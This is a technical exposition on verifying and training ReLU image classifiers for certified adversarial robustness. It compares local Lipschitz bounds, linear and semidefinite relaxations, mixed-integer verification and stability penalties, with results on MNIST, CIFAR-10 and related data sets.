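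The argument still holds even though a ReLU network has no gradient at points where the input to a ReLU is exactly 0. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, fill in the missing gradients with averages of nearby gradients and prove that the maximum gradient norm over an open region then equals the local Lipschitz constant.

For networks with one hidden layer, Raghunathan and colleagues compute a bound on the gradient's size that holds at every input. A ReLU's slope is always between 0 and 1, so they let each hidden neuron have any slope in that range and look for the combination that makes the gradient largest. Some combinations may not occur at any input, which makes the bound loose. Even this simplified search is hard in general, so they bound the maximum with a semidefinite program. For a network with 500 hidden neurons, solving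 the program took about 10 minutes per pair of classes, or around 8 hours for all pairs, but it doesn't have to be repeated for each input.

The table compares the four quantities on two networks at the data point (0.5, 0), with ε = 0.2 in the ∞-norm. One is the two-neuron network from the earlier sections. The other, which we call the steep network, has margin 1 − 20 ReLU(x₁ − 0.6).

| Quantity | Two-neuron network | Margin minus 0.2 × quantity | Steep network | Margin minus 0.2 × quantity |
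|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm at x | 2 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| Maximum over the ball | 2 | 0.6 | 20 | −3 |
| Bound with free ReLU slopes | 2 | 0.6 | 20 | −3 |
| Product of layer norms | 4 | 0.2 | 20 | −3 |

The true minimum is 0.6 for the two-neuron network and −1 for the steep one. If the norm at x were a valid bound, no perturbation could lower the steep network's margin, but moving x₁ to 0.7 changes its answer. The correct bounds of −3 are well below −1 because the inequality assumes the worst slope along the entire path, whereas this margin stays flat for the first half.

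### Flat at the data point and steep beside it

The steep network's gradient at x is exactly zero, so a penalty on that gradient is also zero, and PGD started at x fails because it never moves. PGD started at a random point in the ball succeeds only if that point has x₁ above 0.6, which has a probability of one in four. With thousands of input dimensions, the steep part can fill a far smaller share of the ball. This is called gradient masking, where gradient-based attacks fail although adversarial examples exist.

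Raghunathan and colleagues warn that defences which minimise the gradient norm only at the training points tend to produce networks whose loss curves sharply close to those points, so a linear approximation made there gives little information about the loss in the rest of the ball. They cite earlier observations of gradient masking in networks with saturating activations, networks trained by distillation, and networks adversarially trained with a one-step attack.

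Part of the problem is that such methods minimise a lower bound on the worst-case loss. An optimiser can therefore reduce the training objective by loosening the bound, without making the network more robust. Minimising an upper bound instead favours a tighter bound, because any looseness raises the objective.

The warning applies most directly to penalties that use only the gradient at x. Multi-step PGD and the penalty that compares f(x + εv) with f(x) also evaluate the network away from x, so they can detect a steep drop in the directions they test. Roth and colleagues' linearity measurements suggest that this is often enough, but the measurements covered only random and adversarial directions, and a proof has to rule out a steep drop in every other direction too.

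### When the local norm does certify

If the whole ball lies in one linear region, the gradient is the same everywhere in it. The norm at x then equals the maximum over the ball, and the smallest margin is exactly

m(x) − ε‖∇m(x)‖*.

To use this formula, one has to prove that no ReLU switches inside the ball. Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2018), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, do so by computing the distance from x to each neuron's switching plane, where the input to its ReLU is 0. Let zⱼ be the input to ReLU j. A perturbation of size r changes a linear function by at most r times the dual norm of its gradient, so bringing zⱼ to 0 takes a perturbation of size at least

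|zⱼ(x)| / ‖∇zⱼ(x)‖*.

In deeper layers, zⱼ is piecewise linear, because its gradient changes when an earlier ReLU switches. Until the first switch, every zⱼ in the network keeps the gradient it has at x, so the first switch cannot occur closer to x than the smallest of these distances, which Croce and colleagues call d_B.

In the two-neuron network, both ReLU inputs equal 0.5 at the data point, and their gradients, (1, 1) and (1, −1), both have dual norm 2. The point is therefore 0.5 / 2 = 0.25 away from each boundary where a ReLU switches on or off. A ball with ε = 0.2 lies inside one linear region, so the exact minimum margin is 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.6.

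The same calculation gives a certified radius. Let d_D be the distance at which the linear function at x would change the predicted class. With only two classes, this is the margin divided by the dual norm of the margin's gradient. If d_D is at most d_B, the nearest decision boundary lies inside the region and d_D is the exact size of the smallest adversarial perturbation. Otherwise, the prediction cannot change within distance d_B of x. For the two-neuron network, d_D is 0.5 and d_B is 0.25, so the method certifies a radius of 0.25. The true radius is 0.5, because the margin is never below 1 − 2|x₂|.

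One can improve the result by crossing the nearest switching plane, recomputing the gradients on the other side, and repeating. Croce and colleagues stop after five neighbouring regions. They also require pixel values to stay between 0 and 1, which raised their lower bounds by 20% on average.

Ordinary training leaves the linear regions too small for this method to be useful. Raghunathan and colleagues also report that an earlier certificate required the whole ball to lie in one linear region, which it did not for the networks and radii they studied.

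### Training for larger regions

Croce and colleagues therefore added a penalty to the cross-entropy loss that pushes the switching planes away from the training points. For each training point, their maximum margin regulariser (MMR) is

max(0, 1 − d_B/γ_B) + max(0, 1 − d_D/γ_D),

where d_D counts as negative if the network misclassifies the point. The constants γ_B and γ_D set the distances beyond which the penalty stops, and the best values were usually 1.5 to 2 times the ε at which they evaluated the network. With both constants at 0.3, the two-neuron network incurs a penalty of 0.17, all of it from the first term.

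The second term resembles the penalties of the previous section, because it rewards a large margin and a small gradient at x. The first term instead involves the input and gradient of hidden neurons. In practice, Croce and colleagues averaged the first term over many nearby switching planes, starting with the nearest 10% of hidden neurons and ending with 2%. This moves more planes in each update and speeds up training.

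They tested small convolutional networks with two convolutional and two dense layers. To certify the networks against ∞-norm perturbations, they combined a linear relaxation with an exact solver limited to 120 seconds per image. The table gives their accuracies on 1,000 test images, with ε = 0.1 for MNIST and 2/255 for CIFAR-10, but the clean accuracies cover the full test sets.

| Training | MNIST clean | MNIST attacked | MNIST certified | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 attacked | CIFAR-10 certified |
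|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.1% | 26.0% | 0% | 75.4% | 9.0% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 99.2% | 97.0% | 0% | 73.0% | 47.5% | 11.5% |
| MMR | 98.4% | 94.0% | 94.0% | 65.4% | 42.5% | 39.0% |
| MMR and adversarial | 98.8% | 96.4% | 96.4% | 64.6% | 52.1% | 45.8% |

On MNIST, MMR's accuracy under attack was about three percentage points lower than adversarial training's, but the verifiers could determine whether each image was robust. The loss of accuracy was larger on CIFAR-10, where clean accuracy was ten percentage points lower than with standard training.

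Verification was also much faster with MMR. In a separate test on 1,000 MNIST images, the exact solver ran for almost 2,000 minutes on a network trained without MMR and certified almost none of them. On networks trained with different strengths of MMR, it took 35 to 79 minutes and settled at least 99.3% of the images.

To find out which term was responsible, Croce and colleagues trained more networks with only the second term. They measured two average distances in the 2-norm: the distance within which a linear relaxation could prove that the prediction stays the same, and the distance at which an attack changed it. The true average distance to the nearest input that changes the prediction lies between the two.

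| Data set and hidden layers | Certified distance, both terms | Certified distance, second term only | Attack distance, both terms | Attack distance, second term only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 | 0.69 | 0.35 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| MNIST, 10 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 1.48 | 1.62 |
| Traffic signs, 1 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Traffic signs, 10 | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 1 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.85 | 1.30 |
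| Fashion-MNIST, 10 | 0.68 | 0.13 | 1.18 | 1.15 |

Leaving out the first term lowered the certified distance in all six cases, but the attack distance rose in two, fell in three and stayed the same in one. The certified distance fell most in the networks with ten hidden layers, by a factor of two to five. So a large margin and a small gradient at the training points were enough for the networks to resist the attack about as well, but not to make that resistance provable.

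A certified ball can extend beyond the planes that bound one region. On an MNIST network with one hidden layer, d_B alone certified an average distance of only 0.22, while the linear relaxation certified 0.69. Each ReLU that stays stable tightens the relaxation, even if others switch. The exact case, in which the nearest decision boundary lies inside the region, was common only in some fully connected networks. It applied to over 99% of the traffic sign images for a network with one hidden layer, but to none of the MNIST images for the convolutional network.

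An attack can overstate robustness, and the exact distance, where available, shows by how much. On the traffic sign network, Carlini–Wagner, a strong and widely used attack, found perturbations at least 10% longer than necessary for 18.5% of the test images, and 235% longer in the worst case.

### Two networks that compute the same function

Inside the ball with ε = 0.2, both ReLUs of the two-neuron network are on, so its margin is 1 + 2x₂. The one-neuron network with margin ReLU(1 + 2x₂) computes the same function there, since 1 + 2x₂ stays positive. The two networks therefore have the same gradients throughout the ball and the same true minimum margin of 0.6.

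IBP gives the two networks different certificates. For the one-neuron network, the input to the ReLU lies between 0.6 and 1.4, so the bound is 0.6, which is exact. For the two-neuron network, each ReLU output lies between 0.1 and 0.9, so the bound is 1 + 0.1 − 0.9 = 0.2. Products of layer norms give the same two bounds. The second bound is looser because the network represents the function as a difference between two neurons that rise and fall together with x₁.

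The two networks have the same values and gradients throughout the ball, so neither an attack confined to the ball nor a penalty on the Jacobian at x can distinguish them. A training objective that uses only such attacks and penalties has the same value for both networks, even though one is easier to certify.

The difference can be arbitrarily large. Adding two copies of the neuron ReLU(x₁ − 0.4) to the one-neuron network, with output weights 10 and −10, leaves the function unchanged because their contributions cancel at every input. But IBP allows one copy to be 0 while the other is 0.3, so its bound falls from 0.6 to −2.4. The product of layer norms rises from 2 to 42.

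A linear relaxation is exact for both of the original networks, because all their ReLUs are stable in the ball. It is not exact for the network with the added pair, because the input to those neurons ranges from −0.1 to 0.3, which makes both unstable. The relaxation places one copy on its lower line and the other on its upper line, and the best possible bound is −0.15. Tighter certificates thus still depend on the weights, though less than IBP does.

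Exact verification always gives 0.6, but it may first have to split the added neurons into cases. Adding many such pairs with different switching planes would not change the network's behaviour, but it could force a general-purpose verifier to make many more splits.

MMR does distinguish these networks. The nearest switching plane is 0.5 away in the one-neuron network, 0.25 away in the two-neuron network and 0.1 away when the cancelling pair is present. Its first term depends on how the weights produce the function. This may explain why it improved the certificates when the second term alone did not.

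The objective of adversarial training contains no term that favours the network with the better certificate, but this does not mean that adversarial training must produce networks that are hard to certify. The starting weights, the optimiser and other penalties also influence which of many equivalent networks training reaches. Weight decay, for example, penalises the squares of the weights and so would shrink the cancelling pair.

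Networks with similar accuracy under attack can differ widely in certified accuracy. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) introduced the Cross-Lipschitz penalty, which penalises the squared gradients of the differences between logits, but only at the training points. Croce and colleagues later compared this penalty with adversarial training on MNIST networks with one hidden layer, using 2-norm perturbations with ε = 0.3. Accuracy under attack was 97.5% with the penalty and 97.4% with adversarial training, while certified accuracy was 92.8% with the penalty and 83.1% with adversarial training. Penalising gradients only at the training points can therefore improve certificates in practice, at least in a shallow network.

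Replacing a network with a smaller equivalent one can also make verification easier. In *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs*, Ebihara, Dai and colleagues (2023) bound the local Lipschitz constant with semidefinite programs, but these are too large to solve for practical networks with hundreds of ReLUs. They propose building a smaller network that behaves identically in a neighbourhood of the input and analysing that instead. For the two-neuron network, merging the two ReLUs that are always on would leave the linear function 1 + 2x₂.

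Software can return different gradients for two networks that compute the same function. Jordan and Dimakis give the example 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which equals x everywhere and so has slope 1. PyTorch sets the slope of a ReLU at 0 to 0, so it returns a slope of 2 at x = 0. Jordan and Dimakis prove that such errors cannot occur if the neurons' switching surfaces intersect in the generic way, which is true for all weights except a set of measure zero.

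### Bounding the slope over the whole ball

The remaining approach is to bound the maximum slope over the ball while allowing ReLUs to switch inside it. Hein and Andriushchenko use this to give a guarantee for each input. They choose a radius R, bound the slope over the ball of radius R, and divide the margin by the bound. Since the slope bound is valid only up to R, the certified radius is the smaller of R and the quotient. A larger R covers more perturbations but may include steeper parts of the function, so they search for the R that gives the largest certified radius. In the two-neuron network, the maximum slope is 2 for every R, so the quotient is always 0.5. Choosing R = 0.5 certifies the exact radius, which is twice the radius obtained from the distance to the switching planes.

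Their bound on the slope applies to networks with one hidden layer and smooth activations, under 2-norm perturbations. For each hidden neuron, they find the highest and lowest slope its activation can have in the ball. They write the squared length of the margin's gradient as a sum over pairs of neurons, then use the highest slopes in the positive terms and the lowest in the negative ones. The method extends to deeper networks in principle, but the computation grows rapidly because it has to follow almost every path through the network separately.

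Hein and Andriushchenko compared this local bound with the product of layer norms on networks with 1,024 hidden neurons. Without regularisation, the radius certified by the product was on average 0.69 times the local one on MNIST and 0.22 times on CIFAR-10. The lowest ratio was 0.13, for dropout on CIFAR-10, where the local guarantee was almost eight times as large. Their explanation is that an ideal classifier is nearly constant within each class and changes sharply between classes. The sharp transitions determine the global Lipschitz constant, even if they are far from the data.

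On MNIST, the Cross-Lipschitz penalty improved the guarantees and lowered the ratio to 0.21, so it reduced the slope around the data more than it reduced the layer norms. On CIFAR-10, it did not improve the guarantees significantly. In residual networks with 32 layers, the penalty made the perturbations needed for a successful attack two to three times as large, but the paper had no certificate for networks of that depth.

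Jordan and Dimakis prove that, under a standard assumption about the difficulty of 3SAT, no polynomial-time method can approximate the maximum slope even to within a factor that grows almost as fast as the size of the network. Their algorithm, LipMIP, encodes both the network and its chain rule as a mixed-integer program, with a 0-or-1 variable for the state of each ReLU. The result is exact for single-output networks with the 1- and ∞-norms. The algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case, but stopping it early still gives a valid upper bound.

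A method that takes much less computation adapts the product of layer norms to the ball. Huang, Zhang and Shi (2021), in *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds*, delete the rows and columns of the weight matrices that belong to neurons whose output is provably constant near the input, such as a ReLU that is always off there. Deleting rows and columns cannot increase an operator norm, and Huang and colleagues prove that the resulting bound is tighter than the global one. They also cap each activation at a learned threshold, which creates more constant neurons because a neuron above its cap is constant too. In the two-neuron network, both ReLUs are on throughout the ball with ε = 0.2, so there is nothing to delete and the bound remains 4. The method removes the error from inactive neurons but not from active neurons whose effects cancel.

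Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*, instead apply linear relaxation to the gradient. They extend the network with the operations of the backward pass, so that the final output is the (∞,∞)-norm of the Jacobian, and then bound that output over the ball. A stable ReLU has a known slope of 0 or 1. An unstable ReLU can have any slope from 0 to 1, so they use linear functions to bound the product of this slope and the Jacobian of the later layers from above and below. The earlier method RecurJac is a special case that uses looser interval bounds for these products. If time allows, branch and bound on the ReLU states tightens the result.

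| Method | Result | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Product of layer norms | Global upper bound, usually very loose | One norm per layer |
| Huang and colleagues | Local upper bound, tighter than the product | Efficient enough to use in training |
| Hein and Andriushchenko | Local upper bound for one hidden layer | All pairs of hidden neurons; rises rapidly with depth |
| RecurJac | Local upper bound, relatively loose | Relatively efficient recursion |
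| Shi and colleagues | Local upper bound, tighter than RecurJac | Linear relaxation, with optional branch and bound |
| LipMIP | Exact | Exponential in the worst case |

Shi and colleagues describe LipMIP as limited to networks of up to tens of neurons. On very small networks, their bounds were comparable to the exact values. On larger networks, their bounds were tighter than those of the other approximate methods, and could be computed for practical convolutional networks that earlier methods could not handle.

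## What verifiers can prove about adversarially trained networks

A verifier can fail to certify an image either because an adversarial example exists or because the network is robust at that image but the verifier cannot prove it. Adversarial training directly targets the first problem. Its effect on the second can only be determined by measurement, because the training objective does not distinguish between two networks that compute the same function, even if one is easier to certify.

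Verifiers can prove far more robustness in small networks after adversarial training than after ordinary training, but in larger networks they often prove almost none, even after adversarial training.

### Linear relaxations

In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) compared ordinary and PGD training on MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. They trained one network ordinarily and three with PGD at different values of ε in the ∞-norm, then verified each PGD-trained network at the ε used to train it. The fast relaxation in the table belongs to the same family as CROWN. The best relaxation solves the full linear program, and the exact solver was limited to one hour per image.

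| Training | ε | Clean | Under PGD | Certified, fast relaxation | Certified, best relaxation | Certified, exact solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 98.0% | 89.9% | 64.9% | 73.6% | 86.5% |
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 98.0% | 79.6% | 24.2% | 34.3% | 51.3% |
| Adversarial | 0.03 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 86.6% | 90.0% | 94.2% |
| Ordinary | 0.05 | 98.0% | 46.6% | 0.6% | 2.1% | 6.0% |
| Adversarial | 0.05 | 98.4% | 93.9% | 66.9% | 76.7% | 88.6% |
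| Adversarial | 0.1 | 96.7% | 84.1% | 28.7% | 38.4% | 65.6% |

At ε = 0.05, adversarial training raised certified accuracy by 75 percentage points with the best relaxation and by 83 with the exact solver. Part of this gain came from greater robustness, since PGD succeeded against the ordinary network on more than half of the images. But the images that withstood PGD also became easier to certify. The best relaxation certified 82% of those on the adversarially trained network and 4% of those on the ordinary one.

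Comparing the networks at equal ε disadvantages the ordinary network, though, because 0.05 is close to the distance at which it fails. At ε = 0.02, the ordinary network withstands PGD on 89.9% of the images, and the best relaxation certifies 82% of those, the same share as for the adversarially trained network at 0.05. Adversarial training thus seems to increase the robust distance and the provable distance by a similar factor.

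Salman and colleagues also estimated these distances directly, on ten images from each data set. On MNIST, the smallest perturbation with which PGD succeeded was 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius for both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. The ratio fell below 1.5 only for networks trained to minimise a bound from a linear relaxation. On CIFAR-10, it was between 1.5 and 2 for every kind of training.

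The tightest relaxation in the table is a linear program, and no method that relaxes one neuron at a time can give a better bound. It encloses the graph of each unstable ReLU in the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), where l and u bound the ReLU's input. Salman and colleagues proved that the same limit applies to dual methods, which penalise constraint violations and search for the penalty weights that give the highest lower bound. Even when these methods penalise violations of the original ReLU constraints instead of the relaxed ones, their best bound equals the linear program's. Salman and colleagues call this limit the convex relaxation barrier.

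Reaching the barrier requires solving separate linear programs for the lower and upper bounds of every hidden neuron. The experiments ran on a cluster of 1,000 nodes and took more than 22 years of processor time. For the adversarially trained network at ε = 0.1, the linear programs raised certified accuracy from 28.7% to 38.4%, still far below the exact solver's 65.6%. The barrier applies to verifying a given network, and Salman and colleagues note that training can still produce networks on which even a loose relaxation is accurate.

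### Relaxations that cross the barrier

One way past the barrier is to relax several neurons jointly. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, did this for networks of any depth, whereas their earlier gradient bound applied only to one hidden layer. They illustrate the gain with the same two hidden neurons as in the two-neuron network. Let x₁ and x₂ each lie between −ε and ε, and ask how large

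ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

can become. The true maximum is 2ε. In the linear relaxation, the input to each ReLU ranges from −2ε to 2ε, so the upper lines are (x₁ + x₂ + 2ε)/2 and (x₁ − x₂ + 2ε)/2. They add up to x₁ + 2ε, which can reach 3ε.

The semidefinite relaxation starts from an exact description of a ReLU with input a and output z:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ a, z(z − a) = 0.

The products in the last condition make the problem hard. The relaxation replaces every number with a vector and every product with an inner product. Each vector's component along a fixed unit vector e gives the value of the number it replaces. The result is a semidefinite program, solvable in polynomial time. The relaxation is exact if all the vectors in the solution lie along e.

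In the example, x₁ and x₂ become vectors of length at most ε. The condition z(z − a) = 0 limits each output to half the sum of its input's component along e and its input's length. The two outputs therefore add up to at most

ε + ½‖x₁ + x₂‖ + ½‖x₁ − x₂‖.

This reaches its maximum of (1 + √2)ε, about 2.41ε, when the two vectors are perpendicular. The error has fallen from ε to 0.41ε. The gain grows with the size of the network. For one hidden layer of m neurons with d inputs and random weights of ±1, Raghunathan and colleagues prove that the linear bound is at least md/2, while the semidefinite bound is, with high probability, at most a constant times m√d + d√m.

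They then tested three MNIST networks at ε = 0.1, none of which had been trained for this relaxation. Two had one hidden layer of 500 neurons and had been trained to minimise other certificates. The third, trained with PGD, had three hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 neurons. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 test images.

| Training | Under PGD | Certified, semidefinite | Certified, linear |
|---|---|---|---|
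| Semidefinite bound on the gradient | 85% | 80% | 3% |
| Bound from a linear relaxation | 82% | 80% | 78% |
| PGD | 91% | 82% | 0% |

The semidefinite program took about 25 minutes per image and the linear one about 5. Both used interval arithmetic to bound the hidden neurons, which helps explain why the linear relaxation failed completely on the deeper network. That network had an advantage in this test because it was trained against attacks of size 0.3.

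The verifier's limitations probably explain only part of the nine-percentage-point gap between the attack and certificate results on the PGD-trained network. After the attack, the average margin was 4.5 on the certified images but only 1.2 on the uncertified ones. Raghunathan and colleagues suspect that a stronger attack would succeed on some of the uncertified images.

Depth weakens this relaxation too. *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, 2020) studies the related problem of finding the nearest input whose output falls within a given distance of a target. It proves that the relaxation is exact for one hidden layer under certain conditions on the weights, the target and that distance, and explains why the relaxation is usually loose for several layers. The vector picture gives some intuition for this, since a ReLU whose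 input vector points away from e has more freedom in its output, which feeds the next layer. Raghunathan and colleagues had to limit the lengths of the hidden vectors for this reason. Without those limits, their method failed to certify more than 90% of the images.

Another way past the barrier keeps the neurons separate but uses more information about each one. The triangle depends only on the total input to a ReLU. At the corner x = (ε, −ε), the total input to the first neuron of the example is 0, so its true output is 0, but the triangle allows any output up to ε. A relaxation that also uses the limits on x₁ and x₂ individually can impose

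ReLU(x₁ + x₂) ≤ ε + x₂ and ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ ε − x₂.

These add up to 2ε, which is exact. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) develops relaxations of this kind and reports that a fast propagation algorithm based on them beats the best possible result below the barrier.

### Mixed-integer programs

An exact solver needs a description of the ReLU that allows no false outputs. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, give each unstable ReLU a switch s that is either 0 or 1. If the input z lies between l and u, the output y has to satisfy

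y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ us, y ≤ z − l(1 − s).

These conditions force y = z when s = 1 and y = 0 when s = 0. If s can take any value between 0 and 1, they describe the triangle of the linear relaxation. Stable ReLUs need no switch. For the others, the solver starts from this relaxation and fixes the switches case by case, which is a form of branch and bound.

The limits l and u strongly affect the running time. Tjeng and colleagues first compute them with interval arithmetic, then solve linear programs only for the neurons that still look unstable. On one convolutional MNIST network, verification took an average of 3.5 seconds per image. When they replaced l and u with the symmetric limits −M and M, where M is the larger of |l| and |u|, the average rose to 4,598 seconds.

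The table gives their results for three MNIST networks at ε = 0.1, with at most 1,200 seconds of solving time per image. The fully connected network has two hidden layers of 200 neurons. The other two share a convolutional architecture, but one was trained on a bound from a linear relaxation.

| Network | Under PGD | Certified | Undecided | Unstable ReLUs | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, PGD | 91.0% | 90.3% | 0% | 55 of 400 | 3.7 s |
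| Convolutional, PGD | 95.9% | 92.8% | 3.0% | 546 of 4,804 | 136 s |
| Convolutional, linear relaxation | 95.9% | 95.6% | 0% | 121 of 4,804 | 3.5 s |

For the two networks with no undecided images, the certified accuracy equals the true robust accuracy. These are good results for adversarial training, but both PGD-trained networks were also trained with an ℓ₁ penalty, which adds the absolute values of the weights to the loss. The penalty matters more for certification than the attacks do.

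Solving times for individual images varied widely around the average. On the PGD-trained convolutional network, the solver settled more than half of the images without splitting any ReLUs. For each of the hardest 1%, it explored more than 20,000 cases.

An exact solver with a time limit can prove less than a good relaxation. On the network trained by minimising a semidefinite bound on the gradient, Tjeng and colleagues certified 69% of the test images with an exact solver, while the semidefinite relaxation certified 80% of its sample of 1,000.

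### Why enlarging the linear regions is not enough

Roth and colleagues found that adversarial training lets more ReLUs keep their state under random noise around the data. A network can still be hard to verify when most of its ReLUs are stable. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, trained the same small convolutional architecture with PGD at ε = 0.1 and no other penalty. On average, about 1,518 of its 4,804 ReLUs were unstable, so more than two thirds were stable. With an hour per image, the exact solver proved robustness for only 19 of the first 100 test images, found adversarial examples or errors for 4, and left 77 undecided.

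Since n unstable ReLUs can give 2ⁿ cases, reducing their number from 1,518 to 500 still leaves far too many cases to enumerate, so verification depends on bounds that settle most cases after a few splits. Tjeng and colleagues found that bounds alone ruled out an average of only 3.1 of the 9 rival classes on their PGD-trained convolutional network, compared with 6.6 on the network trained on a linear relaxation. The solver therefore also had to compare the correct class with more than twice as many rivals.

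Testing with random noise also overestimates stability. If a first-layer neuron has weights w, the worst perturbation in the box changes its input by ε times the sum of the |wᵢ|. Uniform random noise in the same box typically changes it by only ε‖w‖₂/√3, because most of the individual changes cancel. For a neuron connected to all 784 pixels of an MNIST image with weights of equal size, the worst change is about 48 times the typical random one, so the neuron can keep its state in every random sample and still be unstable.

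In deeper layers, the verifier's errors make more neurons look unstable. Xiao and colleagues measured this on an MNIST network trained adversarially with extra penalties. They counted the unstable ReLUs using both interval arithmetic and the exact verifier's tighter bounds.

| Hidden layer | Unstable, verifier's bounds | Unstable, interval arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 61 |
| 2 | 185 | 188 |
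| 3 | 32 | 70 |

Interval bounds are exact in the first layer, where the inputs vary independently. Every later layer starts from bounds that are already too wide and multiplies their radius by |W|. Linear relaxations lose less precision, but they also compute each layer's bounds from those of earlier layers, and each additional unstable ReLU (one that can switch between active and inactive) adds error from its triangle relaxation. Deep networks are therefore harder to verify, because they have more unstable ReLUs and looser bounds on each one.

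### Adding a penalty for unstable ReLUs

Xiao and colleagues tried to make networks easier to verify without changing the verifier. They began with sparse weights, which leave fewer variables in the solver's equations. Adversarial training already favours such weights. In a linear classifier, the worst perturbation lowers the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so training against it amounts to an ℓ₁ penalty. They observed a similar trend towards sparse weights in deep networks, but it was too weak to make verification practical.

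They therefore added an explicit ℓ₁ penalty and set weights below 0.001 to zero. They also removed ReLUs that rarely switch, replacing those that were on for less than 10% of the training images with 0 and those that were off for less than 10% with the identity function.

The last addition was a penalty on instability itself. For each hidden neuron with limits l and u, it adds

−tanh(1 + l·u)

to the loss, multiplied by a small weight. If l and u have the same sign, the product is positive and the term lies close to −1. If they have opposite signs and are large, it approaches +1. For the two-neuron network, each ReLU contributes −0.71 at ε = 0.3, where the limits are −0.1 and 1.1, and −0.80 at ε = 0.2, where they are 0.1 and 0.9.

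The limits come from interval arithmetic, so this penalty's gradient passes through bounds that cover the whole ball. Unlike the loss under attack, the penalty can therefore differ between two networks that compute the same function. Interval arithmetic never labels an unstable neuron as stable, so the penalty covers every neuron on which a verifier might have to split, along with some stable ones.

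The table shows results for MNIST at ε = 0.1, and each row adds one of these measures to the row above. The solver ran on all 10,000 test images with a limit of 120 seconds each, except in the first row, which comes from the test on 100 images with a limit of one hour each.

| Training | Clean | Under PGD | Certified | Unstable ReLUs | Mean solving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial only | 99.2% | 95.0% | 19.0% | 1,518 | 2,970 s |
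| + ℓ₁ penalty | 99.0% | 95.3% | 82.2% | 505 | 22 s |
| + small weights removed | 99.0% | 95.4% | 89.1% | 503 | 12 s |
| + ReLUs removed | 98.9% | 95.1% | 91.6% | 278 | 6.4 s |
| + stability penalty | 98.7% | 95.1% | 94.3% | 101 | 0.5 s |

Accuracy under attack stayed at about 95% across all five networks, while certified accuracy rose from 19% to 94%. The solver left 77% of images undecided in the first row but only 0.05% in the last. Since the networks resisted attacks about equally well, the undecided images in the first row were mostly cases where the network was robust but the solver could not prove it.

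The ℓ₁ penalty brought the largest gain, although it depends only on the weights. It makes the weights sparse and shrinks |W|, the matrix by which interval arithmetic multiplies the radius at every layer. Tjeng and colleagues had seen a similar effect without retraining. In the network trained with a semidefinite bound on the gradient, they set the smallest 80% of the first layer's weights and the smallest 25% of the second layer's to zero. Certified accuracy rose from 69% to 82%, while clean accuracy fell by only 0.04 percentage points.

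On MNIST, the stability penalty made solving 4 to 13 times faster, depending on ε, and lowered clean accuracy by less than half a percentage point. A stronger version produced 84% fewer unstable ReLUs than training without the penalty and made verification 65 times faster, but it lowered clean accuracy by one percentage point.

The penalty was less successful on CIFAR-10. In this table, both networks at each ε already use the sparse-weight measures and ReLU removal.

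| ε | Stability penalty | Clean | Under PGD | Certified | Unstable ReLUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | No | 64.6% | 51.6% | 45.5% | 360 |
| 2/255 | Yes | 61.1% | 49.9% | 45.9% | 234 |
| 8/255 | No | 50.7% | 31.3% | 7.1% | 666 |
| 8/255 | Yes | 40.5% | 26.8% | 20.3% | 54 |

At ε = 8/255, the penalty nearly tripled certified accuracy but lowered clean accuracy by ten percentage points. The solver's bounds on true robust accuracy narrowed from 7.1–31.3% to 20.3–22.7%. More solving time could therefore add at most 2.5 points to certified accuracy, and the main remaining problem is that the network is not robust. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a robust CIFAR-10 classifier may need more unstable ReLUs than an MNIST one.

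The gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy can also come from a weak attack. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, without the stability penalty, 40 steps of PGD left 91.6% of the images correctly classified, but the solver found adversarial examples that lowered this to 83.8%. PGD had therefore missed adversarial examples that accounted for about half of the gap between 91.6% and the certified accuracy of 78.0%. Tjeng and colleagues found that PGD is most likely to miss an adversarial example when the nearest one is almost at distance ε, and the adversarial examples that remain after adversarial training tend to be at about that distance.

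### Branch and bound on larger networks

Verifiers have improved greatly since these experiments. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) applied branch and bound to seven-layer adversarially trained networks, using bounds based on those of α,β-CROWN and up to 600 seconds per image. Training used ten-step PGD and an ℓ₁ penalty. The certified figures cover only the first 500 test images of each data set because verification takes so long.

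| Data set | ε | Clean | Under AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 88.2% | 73.3% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 78.2% | 41.6% | 0.0% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 47.2% | 34.2% | 17.4% |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels | 1/255 | 40.3% | 25.3% | 0.0% |

For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the network fails on about 27% of the images, and the verifier leaves roughly another 72% undecided. At 8/255, about 58% are misclassified under attack and 42% are undecided, so the verifier certifies almost no images at either radius. On TinyImageNet, by contrast, it certifies about half as many images as withstand the attack. An ℓ₁ penalty helped the small MNIST network a great deal but was not enough here.

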